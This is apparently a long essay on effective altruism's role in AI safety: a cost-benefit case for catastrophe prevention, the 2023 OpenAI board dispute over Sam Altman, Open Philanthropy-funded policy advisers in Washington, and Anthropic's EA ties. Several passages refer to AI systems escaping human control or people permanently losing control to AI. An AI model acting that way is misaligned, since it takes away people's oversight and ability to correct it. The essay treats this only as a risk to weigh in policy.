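The claim that people can lower the risk is the weakest of the three. When Nanda wrote that a 1 percent chance of extinction and fewer than 500 people working on it felt "totally sufficient", a commenter replied that a problem can be enormous without anyone having a good plan for it. Many people in the field doubt that most alignment research makes a bad outcome less likely, and some think careless work makes it more likely. Longtermism doesn't answer this serious objection, because someone who values the far future above everything else also needs a plan that works.

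Nanda is a good example of how concern for present people can motivate work on AI risk, since he shares so little of the philosophy usually attributed to AI safety researchers. He is highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, on which a world is better the more happiness it contains, so that adding happy people improves it. He has some sympathy for "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. He cares more about people alive today than about people in the distant future, and he didn't really identify as a longtermist. He was still working full-time on AI risk, and three years later he still called himself an effective altruist. The politics newsletter Slow Boring came to the same view from outside the field in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, whose subtitle calls curbing existential risk important "even without big philosophy ideas". Leaders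 who signed later declarations have argued in the same way. *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), by The Elders, begins from a government's duty to protect its citizens.

Bristow and colleagues describe a stereotype, common among critics, that AI alignment researchers are motivated by effective altruism and longtermism. The critics' deeper disagreement is about the facts, because many of them think an out-of-control AI is extremely unlikely in the foreseeable future. Alexander thought it an advantage of his framing that objections would focus on this question. Nanda's argument doesn't depend on longtermism, but it would lose almost all its force if a critic showed that the chance of an out-of-control AI is close to zero.

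### The sum for one government

Shulman and Thornley quantified the argument by asking whether a package of protections against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would pass the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already applies to roads and pollution. The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that tests wastewater for new pathogens, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

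They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for the three dangers, they get a chance of at least 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. They assume that the package would lower the chance for the decade by 0.1 percentage points, which is one chance in a thousand. The rest is arithmetic:

- The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
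- There are 330 million Americans. On average, then, the package saves 181,500 American lives.
- US agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, mostly by looking at how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The result is the value of a statistical life, and the Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million. At that price the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
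- Agencies count future benefits for less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley use the steepest official rate, 7 percent a year, and assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years. That leaves $646 billion.

The package passes because its $646 billion benefit exceeds its $400 billion cost. Each American would pay about $1,200 to reduce their chance of dying by roughly 1 in 1,800, a reduction worth about $1,960 to them today. The calculation doesn't count benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley also calculate that about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and that those years alone are worth about $517 billion.

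They deliberately chose cautious figures. With the figures they think are more reasonable (a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the package is worth about $8 trillion, more than 20 times its cost.

The argument depends on how much the package would reduce risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds like this one and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That is reasonable, but it is only a judgment. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is a stronger claim than it looks, because it means the package would remove more than a quarter of the total risk.

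They don't test what happens if the danger itself is smaller than Ord believes, but their formula makes it easy. If the package always removes the same share of the risk, the benefit shrinks in step with the risk:

| Assumed risk of catastrophe this decade | Benefit on the cautious figures | Benefit on the preferred figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% (from Ord's estimates) | $646 billion, 1.6 times the cost | $8 trillion, 20 times the cost |
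| 0.185% (ten times lower) | $65 billion, 0.16 times the cost | $805 billion, twice the cost |
| 0.0185% (a hundred times lower) | $6.5 billion, 0.016 times the cost | $81 billion, 0.2 times the cost |

If Ord's estimate of the risk is ten times too high, the package is justified on the preferred figures but not on the cautious ones. If his estimate is a hundred times too high, the package is not justified on either set of figures.

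That conclusion applies to the whole package, however, and nearly all the money goes to stopping pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. Even on their cautious values, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk from AI over a century comes to about 1 percent a decade, so researchers and regulators would have to reduce that risk by roughly 1 part in 700. If the risk is ten times smaller, they would have to reduce it by 1 part in 70, and if it is a hundred times smaller, by about 1 part in 7, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion.

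The case for AI safety based on present lives therefore holds even under considerable scepticism about the probability of catastrophe, but there are two reasons to trust it less than the arithmetic suggests. First, Ord's 10 percent is for existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people permanently lose control but survive, and those would not kill 5 billion people. Second, Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic measures without a forecast, whereas there is no comparable historical record for AI. The world has about one pandemic as bad as COVID-19 each century, and preventing a fifth of them would justify the expense.

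The $10 billion also pays for research and rules. It doesn't include the delayed medicines and lost growth that a long halt to AI development would cause, so justifying a halt requires a different calculation with a much larger total.

### When the future has to carry the case

Low probabilities are a harder problem for a donor than for a government. On the cautious US figures, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a million is worth about $650 million to Americans. Alexander calculated that the same reduction saves 7,000 lives on average, and that a donor could save as many through the charities GiveWell recommends for about $30 million. The figures differ so much because the US government is willing to pay millions of dollars to save one American, while a malaria charity can save a child abroad for a few thousand.

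A donor who gives wherever the money saves the most lives would therefore want $10 billion of AI safety work to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3,000, some twenty times the reduction the government needs. If the donor also counts people who may yet be born, the AI work is easily the better choice. So at low probabilities the case for AI research does depend on counting future people, at least for an effective altruist choosing between it and malaria nets.

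Alexander replied that nobody is asking for $30 million to make the apocalypse 0.0001 percent less likely. He said people can't calculate probabilities that small, and he thought $30 million would probably buy a much larger reduction. This accurately described the people working on AI risk in 2022, most of whom thought the danger was large. But it doesn't help someone who thinks the danger is tiny, and Nanda conceded that the arguments about future generations may matter much more for a person who rejects his 1 percent figure.

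The objection about other causes doesn't depend on low probabilities. Several readers pointed out to Nanda that he had shown AI to be important, but not more important than anything else. Someone who works on factory farming can agree that extinction would be dreadful and answer that factory farming is dreadful too. Nanda himself had listed climate change, global poverty and factory farming as justifiable choices, and one commenter thought this conceded the point. If AI is the most important cause, rather than just a very important one, only because of longtermism, then longtermism has large implications for what people should do.

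Nanda answered that most of these disagreements are about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, and that moral questions can wait until someone accepts the facts. That is sound advice about what to discuss first, but the commenter's point stands. A foundation with a fixed budget has to rank causes, and if it does so impartially and with numbers, it is doing what effective altruists do. Most people in AI safety never face that choice. A machine learning researcher deciding between safety and advertising work doesn't need a view on chicken welfare. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, writes that many people now join the field because they care about AI and its risks, not because of EA. That is one insider's impression, but it is what we would expect if the argument from present lives is enough to recruit people.

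MacAskill had a different worry, which he set out in a long reply to Alexander. Even if people who care about the present and people who care about the far future agree on what to do now, he thought the agreement was fragile, and he preferred to promote the goal as well as the means. People persuaded to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Similarly, someone who has learned only that AI might kill them could decide that the risk is small compared with what aligned AI might give them, such as a very long and happy life, and conclude that companies should build it faster. MacAskill said this view was already common in Silicon Valley. Such a person may also take no interest in a future where everyone survives but AI permanently locks in bad values, and MacAskill believed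 that much of the value at stake lay there.

He also doubted that dropping longtermism would be better publicity. In message tests by Rethink Priorities, the public preferred the phrases "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" to "existential risk". When asked which of about ten dangers the government should prepare for, AI came last. Those tests predate ChatGPT. By the time of the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety could cite a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Nanda held to his view in a comment on *We should say more than x-risk is high*, calling longtermism "bad marketing and unnecessarily exclusionary".

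Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose very little if governments spent only what present people would pay for. The best projects for preventing extinction also save lives soon, so they already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. After those, each new project achieves less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak ends civilization. The overall risk is then 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would reduce that risk by half a percentage point. Wastewater monitoring that halves the chance that an outbreak ends civilization would also reduce it by half a point on its own, but by only a quarter of a point if the laboratories were already safer.

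An organization's longtermism would still show in which projects it funds. The clearest example of a project that would fail the test is building refuges, sealed shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save almost nobody alive today, so only someone who cares about the long-term future has much reason to build them. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for them to the extent that citizens want to, and they calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. A longtermist would also move money from work on nuclear war to work on AI, because Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent but the chance that nuclear war permanently ends humanity's prospects at only 0.1 percent.

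The argument that the loss is small works best while governments spend little. Once they have paid for the cheap and obvious measures, the remaining disagreement is over expensive ones. A strong longtermist would accept higher taxes, cuts to pensions and medical care, and slower technological progress for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley reject this partly because voters would never accept it. They add that longtermists should commit to the ordinary cost-benefit standard in politics, in private and in public, even after the cheap measures are funded, because otherwise other citizens will fear that longtermists would go too far if they ever had power.

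They compare this to a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if he believes the man will pay him once they reach town. A voter or official who hears a longtermist recommend a modest AI safety programme is in the driver's position. The programme may be well worth its price to people alive today, but it is still reasonable to ask what the longtermist would want next.

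## The OpenAI board dispute and AI policy staff in Washington

In the year after FTX failed, most people who dropped the EA label did so for personal reasons, such as embarrassment or lost trust. Two events in the autumn of 2023 added professional reasons. In October, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers across the US government. In November, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors blamed effective altruists on the board.

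### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company that sold ChatGPT. Three of its six directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank whose launch Open Philanthropy had funded. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the EA movement, according to *OpenAI's alignment problem* in Platformer.

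Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy. The Daily Beast reported that McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with MacAskill, and that she and Toner were both on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had grown out of Bostrom's Oxford institute. D'Angelo had a much weaker link, as a director of Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. OpenAI itself also had ties to the movement. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky was a director until 2021.

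The board said it had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). It then went quiet, and Altman's allies supplied their own explanation. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Reid Hoffman, a former director, told Microsoft's chief executive that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness", according to an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker. Chris Lehane, who was advising Altman, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup. Within four days Semafor had published an account that put the movement at the centre of the crisis.

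Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within the week. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

An OpenAI spokesman denied the connection, telling a reporter, "None of our board members are effective altruists." That might have been defensible if he meant only that no director used that label, but The Daily Beast found from public information that one director was helping to govern the movement's central charity.

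The directors' explanation has stayed much the same. Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board and blamed a pattern of dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). In May 2026 the former directors testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission. McCauley cited Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior managers (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about those concerns for about a year.

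Former directors have an interest in an explanation that makes them look like ordinary overseers, so testimony from other people is worth more. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos with similar allegations by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

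The departing directors demanded an inquiry as a condition of leaving, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had traced Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about product safety. Outsiders can't easily check this finding. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an April 2026 interview, Farrow discusses the inquiry among cases where insiders thought things were "covered up or deliberately not documented". He contrasts it with WilmerHale's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of pages of findings.

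EA is therefore a poor explanation of who acted and why. Toner and McCauley had two of the six votes and could not have removed anyone without Sutskever and D'Angelo. EA may still have affected how far the two were willing to go, because a director who thinks AI could kill everyone has more reason to act on doubts about the person in charge and less reason to worry about investors. But OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity gave every director a duty to weigh safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers had hired as an expert, testified that no nonprofit board should accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive.

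The EA label may have mattered more in the dispute than EA ideas. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's safety practices unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman confronted her about it. According to press accounts, OpenAI executives discussed her in an internal chat channel that included Sutskever days before Altman's dismissal, and some wrote that the real problem was EA and that the company had to shed its ties to it. If the accounts are right, some executives saw the EA connection as a liability before the board acted.

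### Horizon, RAND and Open Philanthropy's money

A month before the dismissal, Politico's reporter Brendan Bordelon described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a small nonprofit that places technology experts in government. US law lets a nonprofit pay the salary of someone who works in a federal or congressional office. More than a dozen Horizon fellows were working on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The AI fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI.

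Open Philanthropy had paid for the first group of fellows. It was also funding some of the think tanks that advised the same officials, including CSET and the RAND Corporation, which has done research for the US government for decades. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET and was well known in EA. Politico's figures do not include an October 2023 gift to RAND, recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023), or a later grant to Horizon, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

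| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million and $42 million | 2019 and 2021 | Launch and general work |
| Horizon | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | First group of fellows |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | Support from Good Ventures |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |
| RAND | $10.5 million | October 2023 | Policy training, research on China and other projects |

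These grants total about $138 million. RAND received $26 million of that in three gifts, all of which Matheny could spend at his discretion. Reports at the time gave RAND's total as $15 million or $16 million because each left out one of the gifts.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and the fellows were helping to write rules for it. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of Congress's ethics office, compared the arrangement to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent. "It's all kind of hidden," said Suresh Venkatasubramanian,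 a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI and did not steer them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the organization had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that strict rules would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than smaller rivals. RAND and CSET said funders did not influence their findings. Two senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions, and a third said its fellow played only a limited role in AI policy.

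The charge of concealment was partly fair. Horizon listed its fellows and their placements on its website, where Politico found many of them, and Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. But Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. A 2022 document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page omitted this passage. The most awkward evidence was an email from Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and effective altruist. He had shown a plan for licensing advanced AI to about 40 congressional staff members, and he asked other recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the plan was not final.

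The conflict of interest is weaker than it looks, because the two organizations wanted different things. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, while Alstott and Matheny were recommending it. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The method was also not new. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) had already described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

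The story still grew quickly. Within four days, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". In December, Bordelon reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on their most powerful models. In an interview for Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), Bordelon described worry inside RAND that it had become a vehicle for EA ideas. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that members of Congress then warned the government's standards agency about a planned research partnership with RAND.

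Senator Ted Cruz took up the charge in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to Congress, which is a substantial point about influence. But Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, which it was not, and described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic about nine months after his term was due to end. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Matheny had told staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses informed it, and both statements can be true if his staff did the drafting.

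### How people in policy responded

An episode in December 2023 shows why someone in this work might want to avoid the label. A reporter had written about the need to protect model weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy to run a trained AI model. Bordelon's article on RAND and the executive order appeared the next day, and after reading it the reporter searched for the interviewees' connections to EA. The follow-up in VentureBeat reported that all five people who wrote a RAND report on protecting weights had strong EA ties. One of them, Sella Nevo, was described in a profile as "excited about almost anything EA-related". These ties have no bearing on how easily a thief could copy a model, but any researcher who read the article learned that an old profile could become news.

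Nevo replied that EA had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably encountered it. He is right, and a reader can therefore infer little about a particular expert from a link to EA.

In early 2024, VentureBeat interviewed several people outside the EA movement. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, criticized EA for assuming that people can quantify the good they do. Yoav Shoham stressed that he and his company, AI21, were not members. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, spoke of "self-promoted 'effective altruists'" and emphasized that his company had taken no philanthropic money. Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at a large cybersecurity training company, hardly knew about EA's concern with catastrophe. These are only a few people, and two of them competed with Anthropic, but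 Beall and Shoham evidently thought their distance from EA was worth advertising. VentureBeat found that other policy experts knew about EA's influence and preferred to coexist with it rather than criticize it strongly on the record.

People taking government jobs were also identified with EA. When the new US AI Safety Institute wanted to hire Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented him as a key figure in EA. The institute hired him despite the controversy, which was also about his very high estimate of the risk from AI.

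Horizon answered its critics by pointing to its range of people and donors. By 2025 it had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken some too. A source close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of EA, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. The placements and essays are better evidence of breadth than a statement would be, but nobody has published how many fellows came through EA. Horizon also says that its donors span the political spectrum, but millions of dollars have reached it through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy clients, so the public doesn't learn who gave it.

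### Whether the security argument needs EA

Policy people also changed their argument, talking less about extinction and more about terrorists with bioweapons, stolen model weights and competition with China. A critic writing in the newsletter From the New World about the 2024 fight over SB 1047 called this a disguise. The California bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to take safety precautions, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its sponsors. In the critic's account, advocates first argued that AI could cause extinction, then recast the bill as a measure against bioterrorism as opposition grew. He quotes MIRI as saying that many people at other organizations agree with it but in public "say the watered-down version of the message".

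MIRI knows these people, so its remark is good evidence that some of them keep their main worry to themselves. That is a fair complaint about candour, but an official can't use it to judge whether the milder argument is wrong.

Beall replied that the Pentagon had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists arrived in Washington, and that officials who worry about AI have not been duped. Other facts support him. Cohere and AI21 keep their model weights secret for commercial reasons, though Frosst doesn't believe language models are an existential threat. Nevo pointed out that the executive order's provisions on protecting weights repeated promises that companies had made to the White House months before RAND's report. Some supporters of export controls on advanced chips care only about China's army. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, worked with the office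 of Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings in China.

However, people who support the same measure can disagree about how far to take it. A company that sees its weights as a trade secret will spend on security up to what a theft would cost it. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help to kill millions will want it protected against a foreign intelligence service, regardless of how much the company would lose. People can also disagree about which models to license. A rule meant to stop terrorists could exempt models that are useless for making weapons, but someone worried about AI escaping human control would want to license those models too if they were capable enough.

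An official can therefore test a security argument without investigating anyone's personal connections, by asking whether the proposed rule would still make sense if AI never escaped human control. Chip controls and protection against theft clearly would. Requiring a licence for every sufficiently powerful model, whatever it can do, is much harder to defend without that risk, and supporters of such a rule should say openly that loss of control is part of their reason.

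The change of language has not ended the suspicion. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* treated the chip controls, a policy with broad support among security hawks, as a possible favour to Anthropic's investors. Its documents show that Matheny, while working in the White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET, and that Buchanan became one of the architects of the controls. They also show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying him to do the work. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

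Matheny still runs RAND. OpenAI closed two of its safety teams in 2024, and Rosie Campbell, who worked on one of them, left because she saw no way to continue the work there. She testified in 2026 that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley did not have the same kind of safety experience.

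## Anthropic's statements about its ties to effective altruism

Dario Amodei and six colleagues from OpenAI launched Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Altman's allies blamed EA for the crisis at OpenAI on fairly weak evidence. Anthropic has much stronger ties to the movement, but its leaders have mostly played them down. Two of them gave the March 2025 answers that provoked the argument on the EA Forum over the phrase "EA-adjacent".

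### What its leaders have said

When Wired magazine asked about effective altruism for a profile of Anthropic, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, said she was "not the expert on effective altruism", didn't "identify with that terminology", and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

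In a fuller answer for a later profile, Daniela Amodei compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways, but don't have a political affiliation". The profile described Anthropic as having deep roots in EA and noted that neither of the Amodeis had ever publicly embraced the label.

Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that Dario Amodei has told interviewers he isn't a member of the effective altruism movement. Their article covers a memo by a Trump adviser that named him among the people who built the EA network, and it says Anthropic "has been working to distance itself" from that network. They cited the Wired interview, by then eighteen months old, and Amodei's own remarks to the press. Anthropic's position in September 2026 was therefore not new, though reporters had a new reason to quote it.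 In early October, AFP was still reporting that Amodei says he is not part of the movement.

The Amodeis have consistently declined the name "effective altruist", though Daniela Amodei's two answers differ in how much common ground she admitted. Another founder, Benjamin Mann, did accept it before Anthropic existed. He published an essay in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Dossier's *Anthropic’s IPO Will Make Its Effective Altruist-Aligned Founders Worth Hundreds of Billions*, a newsletter article openly hostile to Anthropic.

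### The founders and their pledges

Dario Amodei was interested in effective giving before the effective altruism movement had its name. His sister has said on a podcast that he was a fan of GiveWell in about 2007 or 2008, when it had barely started. Dossier reports that Chris Olah, another Anthropic founder, has recalled Amodei giving it a substantial part of his graduate student stipend in 2012 and 2013. In 2010 Amodei became the forty-third person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He was still on the public register in November 2026, according to madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, a Greek account of reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

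The effective altruism movement did not yet have its name in 2010, when Amodei signed the pledge, so his signature can't quite prove that he is an effective altruist, although critics treat it as proof. Another early signatory has since said that effective altruism became too stupid for him. Amodei can keep the pledge without taking part in the Effective Altruism Forum.

His later connections were closer. He wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and he and Paul Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy while they shared a house with Karnofsky. Those arrangements ended long ago, but through them the man who now runs Anthropic advised the people deciding how EA's largest funder should approach AI.

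A third founder, Jared Kaplan, described the same interest in public in April 2025, a month after the Wired profile. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that he told an audience about a car journey he and Amodei took as doctoral students, which they spent discussing "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good". That phrase is close to the first half of MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, although the two students were apparently discussing it as an interest, not as a cause they belonged to.

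Tom Brown and Jack Clark, also founders, have signed the 10 percent pledge. Askell and Amodei's chief of staff, Avital Balwit, have signed it too. Askell was the sixty-seventh signatory and mentions the pledge on her website. The Journal counted at least 50 signatories among the company's current and former staff and its investors. The Swedish article *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, from Dagens PS, cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 signatories among current and former employees.

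According to the Greek account, the Journal found that Amodei was typical of Anthropic. That is true at the top, where at least three of the seven founders have signed the pledge, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Sixty signers would be about 1 percent of them, and some of the sixty have left. The count leaves out effective altruists who never signed anything, so it is a poor measure of how many work there. It also doesn't show that the typical employee has taken the pledge.

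All seven founders have also promised to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, which KSL values at $112 billion at the price of the November 2026 listing. This promise is separate from the Giving What We Can pledge and much larger. The Economist put a tenth of the three signatories' holdings at about $6 billion, according to madata.gr. Dagens PS notes that the larger promise is voluntary and that the founders can revoke it. The promise alone doesn't make them effective altruists, since philanthropists such as Andrew Carnegie gave away fortunes before the movement existed. Any connection with EA would depend on how the founders choose the recipients, and they have yet to give away most of the money.

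### Karnofsky, Carlsmith and the staff

Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, is the company's closest personal link to EA. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, two months before the Wired profile, and works on safety policy. *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies*, a hostile article in the conservative outlet The Blaze, described him as a current staff member in September 2026.

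Reporters also often mention that Askell was once married to MacAskill, but their former marriage is poor evidence about how Anthropic works. Karnofsky's job there is much better evidence, because Anthropic chose to hire him.

Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic is the best documented, because he wrote several thousand words about it. He had worked at Open Philanthropy since the beginning of 2019 and eventually led the team that investigated its main beliefs about AI, including when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. That team produced Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which Scott Alexander relied on in his argument against longtermist branding. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), published on 3 November, he announced that he had just left and would start at Anthropic in mid-November, where he would help design Claude's character.

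His reasoning resembled that of an EA career decision. He thought working at Anthropic might be the best way he could help the transition to advanced AI go well, and he weighed this against what he might achieve elsewhere. He considered the objection that the company does more harm than good by speeding up the race to build powerful AI. He answered that Anthropic is "net positive in expectation", partly because a frontier company can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting good standards for testing models. He admitted he was less sure of this than he would like. He also thought that whether the company does net good wasn't decisive for his choice, because a person can do good work inside an institution that does net harm.

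Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety field's talent. If most safety researchers work at one company, they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticize it, and a single failure could damage the whole field. He accepted that he was adding to the problem. He had also negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic would have to approve anything about his work there, but he could write freely about other subjects as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself.

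He also told readers how much endorsement to infer, saying that he was substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems escaping human control and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He explained his background, which of his old beliefs he had kept and where he differed from his new employer. The post does not seem to have embarrassed Anthropic, whose communications staff saw it before he published it. This suggests that the company could have given Wired a franker answer without serious harm.

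In a 2025 reply on the Forum, an Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist said they knew many colleagues who did too. The employee thought the company was vastly more influenced by EA than almost any other large firm, but vastly less than an actual EA organization. They found the Wired quotations misleading when taken alone and wouldn't have said them.

That is one person's estimate, but it is more useful than the critic's alternative. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, describes the newly rich staff as open effective altruists, people "hiding in plain sight", or people at least curious about EA. The second description fits anyone who denies being an effective altruist, whether or not the denial is true, so no denial could count against the claim.

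### Early investors

Three of effective altruism's biggest donors invested in Anthropic early on. Jaan Tallinn, who had been a major donor to MIRI, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which valued the company at $550 million before the new money, and Dustin Moskovitz took part in that round and an earlier one, according to the wiki EA Crux Project. Bankman-Fried's companies later invested $500 million.

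FTX's tie to Anthropic ended in 2024, when the exchange's bankruptcy estate sold its stake of roughly 8 percent to institutional buyers, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* recounts. Bankman-Fried's money had helped Anthropic grow when it was small, and the sale helped repay the people he had defrauded.

Moskovitz's tie remains, though he and his wife moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding is at most 0.8 percent of the company. At the listing's valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would be worth up to $12 billion. "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," Moskovitz said. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, added that the shares had not literally gone to his organization.

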